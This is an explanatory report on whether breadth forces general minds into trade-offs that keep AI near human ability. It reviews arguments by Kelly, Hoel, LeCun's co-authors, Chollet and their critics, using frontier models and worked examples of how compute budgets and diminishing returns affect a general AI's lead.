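# Is general intelligence a compromise, and can a general AI exceed human ability?

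## What "general", "human level" and "exceeding" mean in this dispute

General intelligence is the ability to learn a very wide range of tasks. Humans are the standard example, because the same kind of brain can learn to bake bread, argue a court case or calculate a comet's orbit, though it did not evolve for any of these in particular. Several AI companies now aim to build machines with that breadth, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some researchers expect such machines to eventually outdo people at nearly everything.

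Whether they could depends partly on how much ability a mind loses by being broad. A mind that can do many things might have to do each of them less well than a mind devoted to one. On the compromise view, this loss is large enough to keep every general mind, including artificial ones, near human ability. The writer Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel have defended versions of this view, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun part of it. Their critics accept that breadth causes some loss but deny that it puts the limit anywhere near the human level.

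A fair amount of the disagreement is about what words mean. Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether AI will "exceed human ability", because one is comparing it with the average adult and the other with the whole of science.

### General, universal and human-level intelligence

In this report, a generalist is a system trained or evolved for many kinds of task, and a specialist is one trained or evolved for a single kind. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was a specialist. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) observed that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

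Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence for any machine, so they did not limit it to tasks that people care about. They defined universal intelligence, which is far broader than general intelligence, as the ability to do well in every computable environment, meaning every situation whose rules a computer program could in principle simulate.

The difference between the two became a public dispute in December 2025, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to LeCun's claim that human intelligence is not general at all. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are extremely general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, replies that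 with finite time, memory and attention people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but it shows only that people are not universal. If "general" means able to learn a very wide range of tasks, people qualify. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), more carefully called human cognition "general" in a limited sense, with human tasks as the frame of reference.

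"Human level" marks a point on a scale of performance, and a system can reach or miss that point whether it is broad or narrow. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, therefore rate AI systems on two axes: performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, or how many tasks it does that well. Separating the axes makes it easy to find odd combinations, such as high performance with low generality.

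A system can be both general and weak. Legg and Hutter describe a very simple program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did next and what reward followed. Nine times in ten it repeats the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would pick up some regularity in almost any environment, so it scores above Deep Blue on their measure of universal intelligence, yet nobody would put it near human level. This combination is hard to picture mainly because no animal has it. The LessWrong forum entry *relative ability* attributes its absence to the large jump from chimpanzees to humans, which left no species with the human kind of generality at a lower level, and adds that AI might develop along another path.

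An AI system can exceed human ability without being general, and AlphaFold already does. The program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists, as Morris and colleagues note, but it does nothing else.

Broad systems can also be strong in one area and very weak in another. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tested two OpenAI language models on ten areas of human cognition worth ten points each. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 57 out of 100, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. The total hides this unevenness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending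 on what the remaining 20 percent are. Breadth is also a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that Morris and colleagues sort systems only into "narrow" and "general", when five grades of breadth would be better.

### Trade-offs and frontiers

Two abilities trade off when, with fixed resources, more of one means less of the other. Suppose a mind has ten units of some resource, such as hours of practice or brain tissue, to divide between chess and translation, and each unit buys one point of skill. It can have ten points of chess and none of translation, or the reverse, or five of each. On a graph with chess along the bottom and translation up the side, these options form a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10).

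That line is the frontier, the set of ability profiles in which, on a fixed budget of resources, one ability can improve only if another gets worse. Engineers and economists call it the Pareto frontier, and biologists apply the same idea to bodies. An animal that must perform several tasks usually cannot have the best design for all of them, according to *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space*, which gives speed and endurance in lizards as an example.

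Suppose a mind has three points of chess and four of translation. It has the same ten units as the others but gets only seven points from them, perhaps because of bad teaching or an inefficient way of learning. This mind is inside the frontier, so it could gain three points of chess without losing any translation. A mind at (5, 5) is on the frontier and can improve at one skill only by getting worse at the other. So a trade-off can be real without limiting a particular mind's improvement, as long as that mind is still inside the frontier.

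Biologists who study birdsong use this distinction. A bird must narrow its pitch range to trill faster only when it is already singing at the limit of its ability. Researchers use many recordings to estimate this limit as a line relating trill rate to pitch range, and they score each song by its distance from the line. *Skewed performance distributions as evidence of motor constraint* reports that none of the usual statistical methods for drawing the line works well when the distribution of the data changes shape. The limit is therefore hard to find even with two measurable traits and many birds.

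The frontier also moves outward when the budget grows. With thirty units instead of ten, the line in the example runs from (30, 0) to (0, 30). A generalist at (15, 15) then beats the ten-unit chess specialist at chess and the ten-unit translator at translation, even though the two skills trade off exactly as before.

For the same reason, trade-offs can be invisible in a comparison of individuals. Write the two skills as X₁ and X₂ and the budget as Y, so that X₁ + X₂ = Y. This is the simplest form of what biologists call the Y-model, which *Relative flux trade-offs and optimization of metabolic network functionalities* sets out. It follows that

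cov(X₁, X₂) = ½ [var(Y) − var(X₁) − var(X₂)]

where "var" measures how much a quantity differs between individuals and "cov" is positive when the two skills rise and fall together. If everyone has the same budget, var(Y) is zero and the covariance is negative (provided that people divide their budgets differently): the keen chess players translate badly. If budgets differ a lot, var(Y) can outweigh the other terms, and the people who are good at chess tend to be good at translation as well. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* draws the practical lesson for animals that must fend off two kinds of enemy. The trade-off shows up as a negative correlation only when individuals differ more in how they divide their resources than in how much they have. A positive correlation between two abilities is therefore no proof that they do not trade off.

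The straight line is a simplification. Where two skills share a component, as arithmetic and algebra do, a unit devoted to one may also improve the other, and in that range there is little or no trade-off.

### Senses of "exceeds human ability"

Any claim about exceeding human ability raises two questions, both asked in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026): on what tasks, and compared to which humans? Writers have given at least four answers.

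The lowest bar is to beat the average adult at most tasks. Genewein and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, place AGI at about this level, defining it as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and explicitly do not require the pooled knowledge of all such adults. The "Competent" level proposed by Morris and colleagues requires matching the median *skilled* adult, so a machine's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This test is harder than it first appears, because the median working translator translates much better than the median person.

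A higher standard is to beat the best expert at each task. No human comes close to meeting it, since a world champion in one field is ordinary in most others. The statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that would meet it, one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Similarly, a system at the top level of Morris and colleagues' scheme outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks. They don't specify the required share of tasks, but they expect it to be very high and short of 100 percent.

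A still higher standard is to beat all people working together. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "superintelligence" for something close to this. The AI would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts can use only the technology of 2010. Without a cut-off like this, the standard would rise with every new tool, and in the extreme case the experts could win by building a superintelligence to solve the problem.

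Last, an AI might beat every person at everything, though in simple games nobody can do better than a competent human. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, and then even a perfect machine can only draw. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) allows for this by defining a superhuman AI as one that outperforms a human player in at least one game and never does worse than that player in any. A single human skill that the machine lacks would be enough to show that it doesn't exceed people in this sense.

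Claims to exceed human ability can differ in the margin of victory as well as the opponent. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky distinguishes "weakly superhuman" performance, which beats all people most of the time and most people all of the time, from "strongly superhuman" performance, which beats everyone by a wide margin. For example, a chess program that narrowly beats the champion over a long match differs from one that never loses.

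The *relative ability* entry compares AI systems with their own programmers or operators. This is the relevant comparison for some purposes, such as judging whether those people can foresee what the system will do, and it can give a different result from all the others. A chess program may beat the weak player who wrote it but perhaps nobody else. An AI that beats the average adult at programming may still be worse at it than the engineers who built it.

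Two imaginary systems show how much these senses differ. One performs like a good professional, at about the 90th percentile, in every field, but is the best in none. The other beats every living person at every task except reading the mood of a close friend.

| Does it exceed … | Good professional in every field | Champion at all tasks but one |
|---|---|---|
| the average adult at most tasks? | Yes | Yes |
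| the best expert at each task? | No | Yes, with one exception |
| all people working together? | No, if it works alone | Depends on how far teams outdo champions |
| every person at everything? | No | No |
| its own makers? | In most fields, though perhaps not in AI research | Yes, with one possible exception |

If AI progress stopped at the level of a good professional, someone who predicted that AI would never surpass the best experts would have been right, but someone who predicted the same about the average adult would have been wrong. Genewein and colleagues would arguably still call that system a form of superintelligence, since no human performs that well across so many fields.

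### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for the compromise view often slide between three statements that differ a good deal in strength.

One is that specialists beat equally resourced generalists. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, because energy is finite, a system that spends its whole supply on a few tasks will do them better than a system that spreads the same supply over many, and that the share for each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows without limit. They allow that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. They make this claim without expecting AI to stay near human ability. Their stated goal is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and they think specialization is the way to get there.

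Another claim is that no mind is best at everything. This is close to trivial if the comparison includes every possible device. A device that stores a safe's combination will open the safe faster than any genius who has to work the combination out. But the claim compares a mind with other possible minds and machines, not with people. A general AI could be worse at each task than some narrower machine and still be better than all humans at every task.

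Only the remaining claim sets a human-level ceiling, meaning that a general AI cannot do much better than people across the range of things people do. Trade-offs imply this ceiling only if two further premises hold, as the chess-and-translation example shows. First, people must already be on or near the frontier. If the typical human is at (3, 4), a better-organized mind with the same ten units can beat them at both skills. Second, the AI's budget must not be much larger than the human one. A machine with thirty units can beat a human at (5, 5) at both skills, even though that human wastes nothing. Neither premise follows from the existence of trade-offs, however widespread they are.

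Anyone who claims that general AI has a ceiling has to say which people it is measured against. It is a bold prediction that no general AI will ever do much better than the average adult, and a single broad and competent system would refute it. The claim that none will ever do much better than all of humanity working together is far easier to defend, and it allows for machines more capable than any person who has ever lived.

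## The view that general minds are compromises

Kelly and Hoel made most of the case for the compromise view in separate 2017 essays. LeCun and three co-authors defended some of the same premises in 2026, although they expect AI to surpass people. All of these writers reject the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that minds have more or less of.

### Intelligence as many abilities

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly (2017) objects to a chart in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that shows intelligence as a single line rising from small animals to human geniuses. People who picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, can easily imagine it rising far past the human level.

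Kelly thinks the single line from less to more intelligent is a myth. He argues that nobody has scientific grounds for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Squirrels can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but they are weaker than humans in other ways. He sees each species' intelligence as its own bundle of many kinds of thinking, including deduction, spatial reasoning, emotional intelligence and several sorts of memory.

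Calculators already beat people at arithmetic, and Kelly expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that exist nowhere in biology, much as they achieved flight with propellers and fixed wings instead of copying the flapping of birds. He therefore predicts hundreds of new kinds of artificial mind that exceed people at many things without being superior to them overall.

Hoel agrees with most of this in an essay for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He calls Bostrom's picture "deistic" because it puts rocks at one end of a scale and a god-like AI at the other. He prefers an "evolutionary" picture, in which each intelligence fits some small part of the space of all possible problems. But he is less hostile than Kelly to measurement, and accepts that IQ scores capture real differences between people and that Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a workable definition for machines.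 He argues that even Einstein would score badly on their measure, since most possible problems resemble finding the two pixels on a television screen that have exactly the same color.

Other researchers hold similar views of intelligence without proposing a ceiling. In Preposterous Universe's *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describes a trade-off between exploring the world and exploiting what one already knows, and argues that childhood is a time for exploring. According to the description of her talk in Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission versus truth*, she associates old age with caregiving and passing on culture. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others.

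Kelly goes further and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, but that doesn't follow. If one mind is better than another at every ability, it is the better mind however we weigh those abilities. Because intelligence has many dimensions, some pairs of minds, such as a squirrel's and a parrot's, are impossible to rank, but other pairs are easy to rank. And if the phrase had no meaning, neither would the prediction that AI will *not* be smarter than humans.

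### Why breadth would cost depth

Kelly thinks a mind designed to do everything would be like a Swiss army knife, passable at many jobs and excellent at none. He takes this from engineering, where no design is best in every respect. "You can only have tradeoffs," he writes, and he applies the rule to everything made or born. His evidence is that two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a group can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. In *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly finds general intelligence as incoherent as a "general machine", and thinks there will probably always be devices that exceed humans at some challenges and not at others.

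The history of machines is weak evidence for this view, because a machine that does many different jobs may not exist simply because too few people would buy one. A builder who already owns a crane and a saw would gain little from a single machine that does both jobs, or from one that does both and can also run.

Hoel offers a better argument, based on evolution. He asks readers to imagine a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than whatever currently lives there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, survive harsher conditions than a tardigrade (a hardy microscopic animal), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Such a creature can be defined but could not exist, because a mutation that helps an organism in its present surroundings will often, and perhaps always, harm it in others.

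Hoel thinks the same is true of minds. No single brain or neural network could play perfect Go, find the matching pixels in an instant, move with agility, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor immense numbers quickly and plan world domination. He argues that adapting a mind to one kind of problem handicaps it at another, and calls this the "No Free Lunch principle" after the no-free-lunch theorems. Those theorems show that all learning or search methods perform equally when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Hoel admits that real problems are not all equally likely, so he treats the theorems as an example of his principle, not as proof of it. He expects the principle to apply more strongly in more varied and changeable environments.

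He had two pieces of evidence about AI. Julian Togelius, who studies intelligence by designing programs that play computer games, and his colleagues had compared such programs across a range of games. None did well on all of them, even though the games were not very different. It was also notoriously hard to get a neural network trained on one task to perform well on another. Both observations fit a trade-off, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the programs of the time were not very good. A weak program can fail at several games even if being good at one did not make it worse at the others.

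Goldfeder and colleagues argue mainly from limited resources. They point out that a system with finite energy has almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks, and that even simple kinds of planning can become intractable in the worst case. A system prepared for any environment would face those worst cases, while a specialist can restrict itself to environments whose regularities it can use. These are good arguments against universal intelligence but much weaker ones against general intelligence. People do a very large but finite number of kinds of task. An AI that had to do only those could devote a meaningful share of its energy to each, and would never meet most of the worst cases.

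They sum up the argument in a slogan: the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. They think it highly unlikely that a system with both jobs would beat a specialist at either. But they allow an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each question to a different set of its own parameters. Some large models already work this way. Such a system is a collection of specialists that users see as one generalist. Broadening it means storing more specialists, but no existing skill has to get worse. This exception narrows the slogan to an argument against making the same parts do everything, which still allows for building one system that can do everything.

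The argument also has an economic version. Hoel expects specialists to outcompete any general intelligence that does only moderately well across many problems, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect the market to neglect models that are too costly or inaccurate in the areas that matter. This could explain why companies might not build or sell generalists, but it doesn't limit how good a generalist could be.

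### Human blind spots

If people are not really general, they are a poor model for a general machine. LeCun made this point on a podcast in December 2025, where he called general intelligence "complete BS". According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he said that people are general only "in all of the problems that we can imagine", and that there are many problems they cannot imagine. (These were the remarks that Hassabis answered.)

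Some people call humans general because an educated adult can do many things, from planning to fine motor work. Others do so because a person can train for almost any job, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that both groups define generality by what humans can do, so humans qualify by definition. In their view, evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and people cannot see which abilities they lack. This would also explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess.

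Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. They argue that he is not actually good at chess. Programmers can now write software that plays far better than he does without much difficulty, so the game is not especially hard as a computation. Humans are bad at it, and Carlsen looks brilliant because people compare him with other people.

Carlsen represents the peak of human adaptation to chess, yet he plays far below what is possible, which is a problem for the view that there is a human-level ceiling. A defender of the ceiling can reply that Carlsen's brain also has to see, walk, talk and understand other people, while a chess program only plays chess. His weakness at chess might therefore be a result of his brain's breadth, as the compromise view predicts. Chess programs can't settle this, because they are specialists. A broad system that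 played chess better than Carlsen and also matched people at most other things would be strong evidence against the ceiling.

The blind spots matter less than they seem to, because the dispute about a ceiling concerns tasks that people do and can therefore imagine. If there are also many useful tasks that no human can do or even think of, AI has more room to exceed people.

### How close the limit might be

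According to the arguments so far, there is some limit on what one mind can do. Kelly suggests that this limit may be close to human intelligence. He writes that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so intelligence is probably finite too. People tend to assume that the limit is far above them, but Kelly asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?", or only a short distance below it.

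Kelly gives no evidence that people are at the limit, and asks instead what evidence there is that they are not. His own essay contains some. He thinks each kind of thinking has its own limit, and his examples of calculators and search engines show that people are nowhere near the limit in arithmetic or memory. His list of possible minds also includes one like a human mind "just faster in answering", which he considers the easiest to imagine. It would beat people at any task where speed matters, and Kelly doesn't say what ability it would have to give up. His examples from physics don't support his view either. As a reader commented under Hoel's essay, nothing can go faster than light, but machines can stay below that limit and still be very fast by human standards.

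Kelly also argues that what a mind is made of affects which kinds of thinking it can do quickly. In theory, any computer can carry out any computation if it has unlimited memory and time, but real minds have limited time to respond. He concludes that only something very like human brain tissue could think in a very human way, and that growing such tissue would be expensive when people can already make a human in nine months. If he is right, silicon minds will be unlike human ones, but his argument doesn't limit how capable they can be. Kelly himself says that thinking differently from humans is AI's chief asset.

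He ends by admitting he could be wrong. He considers superhuman AI highly unlikely but not impossible, and he supports efforts to make AI friendly, just as he supports preparing for asteroid strikes.

Hoel has since changed his position more openly, in a note added to his 2017 essay. He stands by the No Free Lunch principle and still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, but he accepts that individual AI agents now do very well at many tasks without the switching between separate modules that he had described. He expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime and doubts only that it will have the "genie-like properties" that Bostrom and others expect of a superintelligence.

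If a machine can match both the breadth and the skill of a person, as this concession allows, then breadth alone doesn't keep machines below the human level. Something else would have to stop them just above it, and the No Free Lunch principle doesn't explain why they would stop there.

After the note, Hoel wrote in *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (The Intrinsic Perspective, September 15, 2026) that he had got "several critically important things wrong about AI" and that his opinions had shifted more than once. He mentioned that AI had solved a few of the greatest open problems in mathematics that summer. The essay's subtitle calls for a ban on "smart machines making smarter machines". In 2017 he had thought the danger of such a runaway process was radically overblown.

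### The argument in steps

Put together, and with its unstated premises filled in, the case for a human-level ceiling looks like this:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities and is not a single quantity.
2. Every mind has limited resources, and its abilities compete for them more than they help each other.
3. Therefore no mind can be best at everything.
4. The human mind is already on or close to the frontier, so no mind with the same resources could be much better across the board.
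5. A general AI will not have a much larger budget of resources than a human mind.
6. Therefore a general AI cannot do much better than people across the range of things people do.

Kelly and Hoel mainly argue that no mind can be best at everything. Kelly only asks whether people are near the frontier, and Hoel hardly discusses it. Neither argues that an AI's budget must stay close to the human one. Kelly observed that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially. He meant this as a criticism, since he saw no similar growth in what the systems could do, but exponential growth in resources is hard to reconcile with a fixed budget.

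Kelly's firmest prediction is also weaker than the claim that AI can't exceed human ability. He says that no single entity will be better than people at everything they do. An AI could beat every living expert at every task except reading a friend's mood without contradicting that. Hoel's superorganism has to beat the specialist in every environment, so its impossibility doesn't rule out a mind that beats every human.

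Goldfeder and colleagues accept that abilities compete and that no mind is best at everything, but they don't think people are near the limit. They use "superhuman adaptable intelligence" to mean AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any human task, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns something new, not by a checklist of skills. They think human performance can be a helpful reference early in development but is the wrong target. A system that improves by playing against itself or exploring a simulation can pass the human level without imitating people.

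They also accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on expert knowledge of a field. So they don't treat an AI's budget as fixed at the human level. They would rather spend a large budget on strong specialists, which engineers can combine where necessary, than on a single all-purpose mind.

Goldfeder and colleagues therefore disagree with supporters of AGI less than it seems. A system that could learn to beat people at anything they do would have superhuman general intelligence, in the usual sense. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" for such a system, but they still want AI researchers to build it.

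### From "no mind is best at everything" to "general minds stay near us"

The reader who commented on Hoel's essay pointed out that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that no-free-lunch theorems did not prevent this. The reader added that even if there is a frontier, humans could be a long way from it. Arguing for a human-level ceiling therefore requires showing that humans are close to the frontier.

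Chollet has made the most direct recent case that general minds are compromises. In posts from March 2026, which the writer Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. In his earlier work he defined it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He suggests that raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, because before long further work barely changes the ball. He thinks smart people are not quite at the bound.

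Chollet doesn't measure how far from the bound people are, so this is a conjecture. It also concerns efficiency, which is only part of ability. A system that learns no more efficiently than a person, but from a thousand times as much experience, could end up far more skilled. Chollet agrees that machines will have other advantages, including faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he says people can get most of these from external tools. Smith doubts that tools and teamwork are enough. People who work together have to put what they know into a form others can grasp, while an AI can use patterns in huge amounts of data without simplifying them for anyone.

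Smith has also suggested a narrower version of the idea. People may specialize in a few skills, such as drawing conclusions from sparse data, exercising judgment and explaining themselves in words, and be near the maximum only in those. AI would then overtake the mathematician Terence Tao at mathematics, but might never be much better than a thoughtful person at recommending a film. This limit is more plausible than a general one because it doesn't conflict with what calculators and chess programs can do. AI could still far exceed people in mathematics and any other field that doesn't depend mainly on those skills.

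Even if the human mind were exactly on the frontier, an AI could do better at the tasks people care about today, because evolution did not select people for science or finance. As the same reader noted, an AI could give up the ability to throw stones accurately at mammoths in exchange for better predictions of the stock market. It would lose nothing that matters in a modern office, and it could beat people at most of the work there with the same resources.

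An AI's budget can grow. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, argues that the trade-offs constraining human cognition do not limit artificial superintelligence. A person can't add a second brain, but a company can add computing power by building another data center. The new capacity costs money and uses energy, and it won't improve every skill equally. But the ceiling would hold only if the new capacity raised hardly any skills above the human level.

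The remaining assumption is that skills compete more than they help each other. Some clearly do compete within one brain, as exploring and exploiting do on Gopnik's account. But software can change its settings to suit the task, or run different specialists for different tasks, so it can avoid some of these conflicts. Skills can also support each other, as Goldfeder and colleagues accept for tasks with a common structure. When tasks have no common structure, training a model on one can make it worse at another, which is called negative transfer. General AI would be limited to human level only if these losses outweighed the gains across most of what people do, and continued to as models grew.

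## The view that trade-offs leave room far above human ability

Many critics of the compromise view accept the trade-offs but dispute where the limit lies and whether a machine has to work with resources no greater than a human's.

### A limit of unknown height

The reader who brought up the speed of light in a comment on Hoel's essay chose an extreme case. Light travels about 300 million meters a second and a top sprinter runs about ten, so a firm limit on speed still leaves room for something 30 million times faster than the sprinter.

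Hoel replied that he had meant something else. He accepts that one mind can be better than another, but thinks that intelligence, like evolutionary fitness, has no highest peak. The reader answered that even if there is no best mind, a large class of minds with different strengths could all be well above the human level. In the chess-and-translation example, no point on the frontier is best at both skills, but a mind at (5, 5) beats one at (3, 4) at both.

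This reply shows that we can't conclude that the limit on intelligence is near human ability merely because there is one, but it gives no reason to think the limit is far away. We know that sprinters are far slower than the physical limit because physicists have measured the speed of light, but nobody has measured the greatest possible intelligence.

### Whether people have reached the frontier

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* offers some positive reasons. Evolution selected brains for leaving descendants, and human ancestors did that in groups. In a group, a likeable person can benefit from other people's cleverness without being clever, so part of the brain's budget went to winning allies and fitting in. The essay concludes, like the reader who mentioned throwing stones at mammoths, that an artificial mind could give up many biological skills at little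 cost. (It also lists physical constraints on brains, such as heat and the width of the birth canal.)

The paper also argues that people's quick judgments rely on rough shortcuts, and that people can often see a more accurate way to reason and learn it with effort. Someone who learns to work out probabilities on paper gets better answers from the same brain, so that person was inside the frontier, at least for problems where there is time to write things down. A defender of the compromise view can reply that learning takes years and that careful calculation is too slow for most of daily life. But a faster machine could have time to calculate in situations where people have to guess.

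The essay also argues against Hoel's view that abilities trade off against each other, on the grounds that people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others. This argument is weaker, because differences in people's total resources can hide a trade-off, as the Y-model shows.

In the discussion under his LessWrong post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Stuart Armstrong suggested that a small amount of understanding and planning achieves a lot. Wei Dai, another contributor, pointed out that a slowly evolving species would then start to build technology soon after it crossed a fairly low threshold. Humans were the first species on Earth to do so, and would therefore be only a little above that threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes a harsher version of the same thought, in which the most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking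 on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all.

Wei Dai also looked at differences between people. He saw little sign of diminishing returns to general intelligence all the way up to John von Neumann, who made major contributions to mathematics, physics and computing. It would be a surprising coincidence if returns started to fall just above the cleverest known person. Armstrong replied that human abilities may be correlated only because of how human brains are built, and that an AI's abilities need not be. Another participant thought there were suspiciously many unstable chess grandmasters, mathematicians and composers, which would suggest that extreme talent has drawbacks.

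Von Neumann's brain must have run on roughly the same energy as anyone else's. If he was better than the typical person at most intellectual work, then the typical person is well inside the trade-off frontier. His example can't show how much room there is above him.

### A larger budget

Even if every human were on the frontier, a machine could have far more resources. Shane Legg, who defined universal intelligence with Hutter, compared a brain with a data center in the 2025 Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. A brain weighs a few pounds and uses about 20 watts, and its channels carry one or two hundred signals a second at about 30 meters a second. A data center can weigh several million pounds and use 200 megawatts, with channels that run at 10 billion cycles a second and signals that move at the speed of light. Legg estimates that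 the data center is ahead by a factor of between a million and a hundred million on all four measures. He says human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit of what is possible.

These figures measure equipment rather than ability. *There are no free lunches* concedes that brains still beat supercomputers at many low-level tasks because so many parts of a brain work at the same time. Data centers also tend to run many copies of a model for many users, so no single copy gets the full 200 megawatts.

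The budget is growing too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of AI methods by about 3. Together these multiply to about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They say that effective compute would be ten billion times larger after a decade if these trends held, but that growth could slow well before then.

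A machine can use this budget in ways that people can't. Genewein and colleagues note that language models can already read several books in seconds. Engineers can copy an AI together with everything it remembers, and what one copy learns can go directly to the others. An AI doing research could work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. People can also add colleagues to a project, but they have to share what they know by speaking and writing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) identifies this slow communication as the main limit on human groups.

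More time does not help a mind that lacks the necessary ability. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one participant thought that human minds running a thousand times faster would endanger everyone else. Another replied that he did not worry about chicken minds running a thousand times faster. A chicken could not prove a theorem however long it had. The case for a larger budget is therefore strongest for tasks that people can already do to some degree and that are known to benefit from more time, memory or practice.

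### How much lead a larger budget buys

The chess-and-translation example assumed that every unit of resources adds the same amount of skill. But the first hundred hours of practice usually help more than the next hundred. If skill instead equals the square root of the resources spent on it, doubling a skill takes four times the resources.

With a budget of 100 units, a specialist who puts it all into one skill reaches a level of √100 = 10. A generalist who splits the same budget evenly between two skills reaches √50, or about 7.1, in each. Breadth lowers performance in each skill here, as the compromise view holds.

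A machine with 10,000 units could split them evenly between two skills and score √5,000, or about 70.7, in each, roughly seven times the small-budget specialist's score. It could also spread them evenly over 100 skills and score 10 in each, matching a hundred different small-budget specialists at once. The trade-off still applies, since a specialist with 10,000 units would score 100 in its one skill, higher than the machine scores in any.

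The lead is much smaller if returns diminish faster. Suppose skill equals log₂(1 + resources), so each doubling of resources soon adds only about one point.

| Mind | Skill with square root | Skill with logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist, 100 units | 10 | 6.7 |
| Generalist, 100 units over two skills | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Generalist, 10,000 units over two skills | 70.7 | 12.3 |
| Generalist, 10,000 units over 100 skills | 10 | 6.7 |
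| Specialist, 10,000 units | 100 | 13.3 |

With a hundred times the budget, the two-skill generalist now scores 12.3 points instead of 5.7, a little over double. On the square-root curve, its score was ten times as high. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, this machine would gain only about 3.3 points a year. They too say that progress will be slow if each equal step in capability needs exponentially more compute.

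But with logarithmic returns, splitting a budget between two skills lowers each by only about one point, whether the budget is 100 or 10,000. Someone who relies on steep diminishing returns to argue that AI will stay near the human level is therefore no longer making the compromise argument. On their account, the limit exists because extra resources add so little, and a specialist would face much the same limit as a generalist.

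The generalist in the bottom row of the table still matches a small-budget specialist in 100 skills on either curve, because each of its skills gets the same 100 units that the specialist had. Whatever the returns, a machine with n times the specialist's budget can match the specialist in n skills, provided that the skills don't interfere with each other.

Some skills may also have a maximum. Chollet's comparison with making a ball rounder suggests a curve that flattens out, such as 10 × resources ÷ (resources + 10), which approaches 10 but never reaches it. On this curve, a person with 50 units of resources scores 8.3 and a machine with 5,000 scores 9.98. The machine scores higher, but hardly anyone would call it far superior. Noughts and crosses clearly has a maximum of this kind, and Legg accepts that other tasks may be so computationally difficult that even a superintelligence could not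 do them much better than people.

A statistician who commented under *There are no free lunches* raised two proven limits. Any method that sorts a list of N items by comparing them needs on the order of N log N steps, and a fixed set of noisy data contains a limited amount of information. These limits apply to people too, and are often far above what people manage. A computer subject to the sorting limit can still put a million names in order much faster than a clerk can.

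### Hassabis and LeCun on finite minds

The argument between Hassabis and LeCun in December 2025 was partly about how much a finite budget matters. LeCun used chess as an example, saying on the podcast that "we suck" at it because people search through possible moves too slowly and have too little memory to keep track of them.

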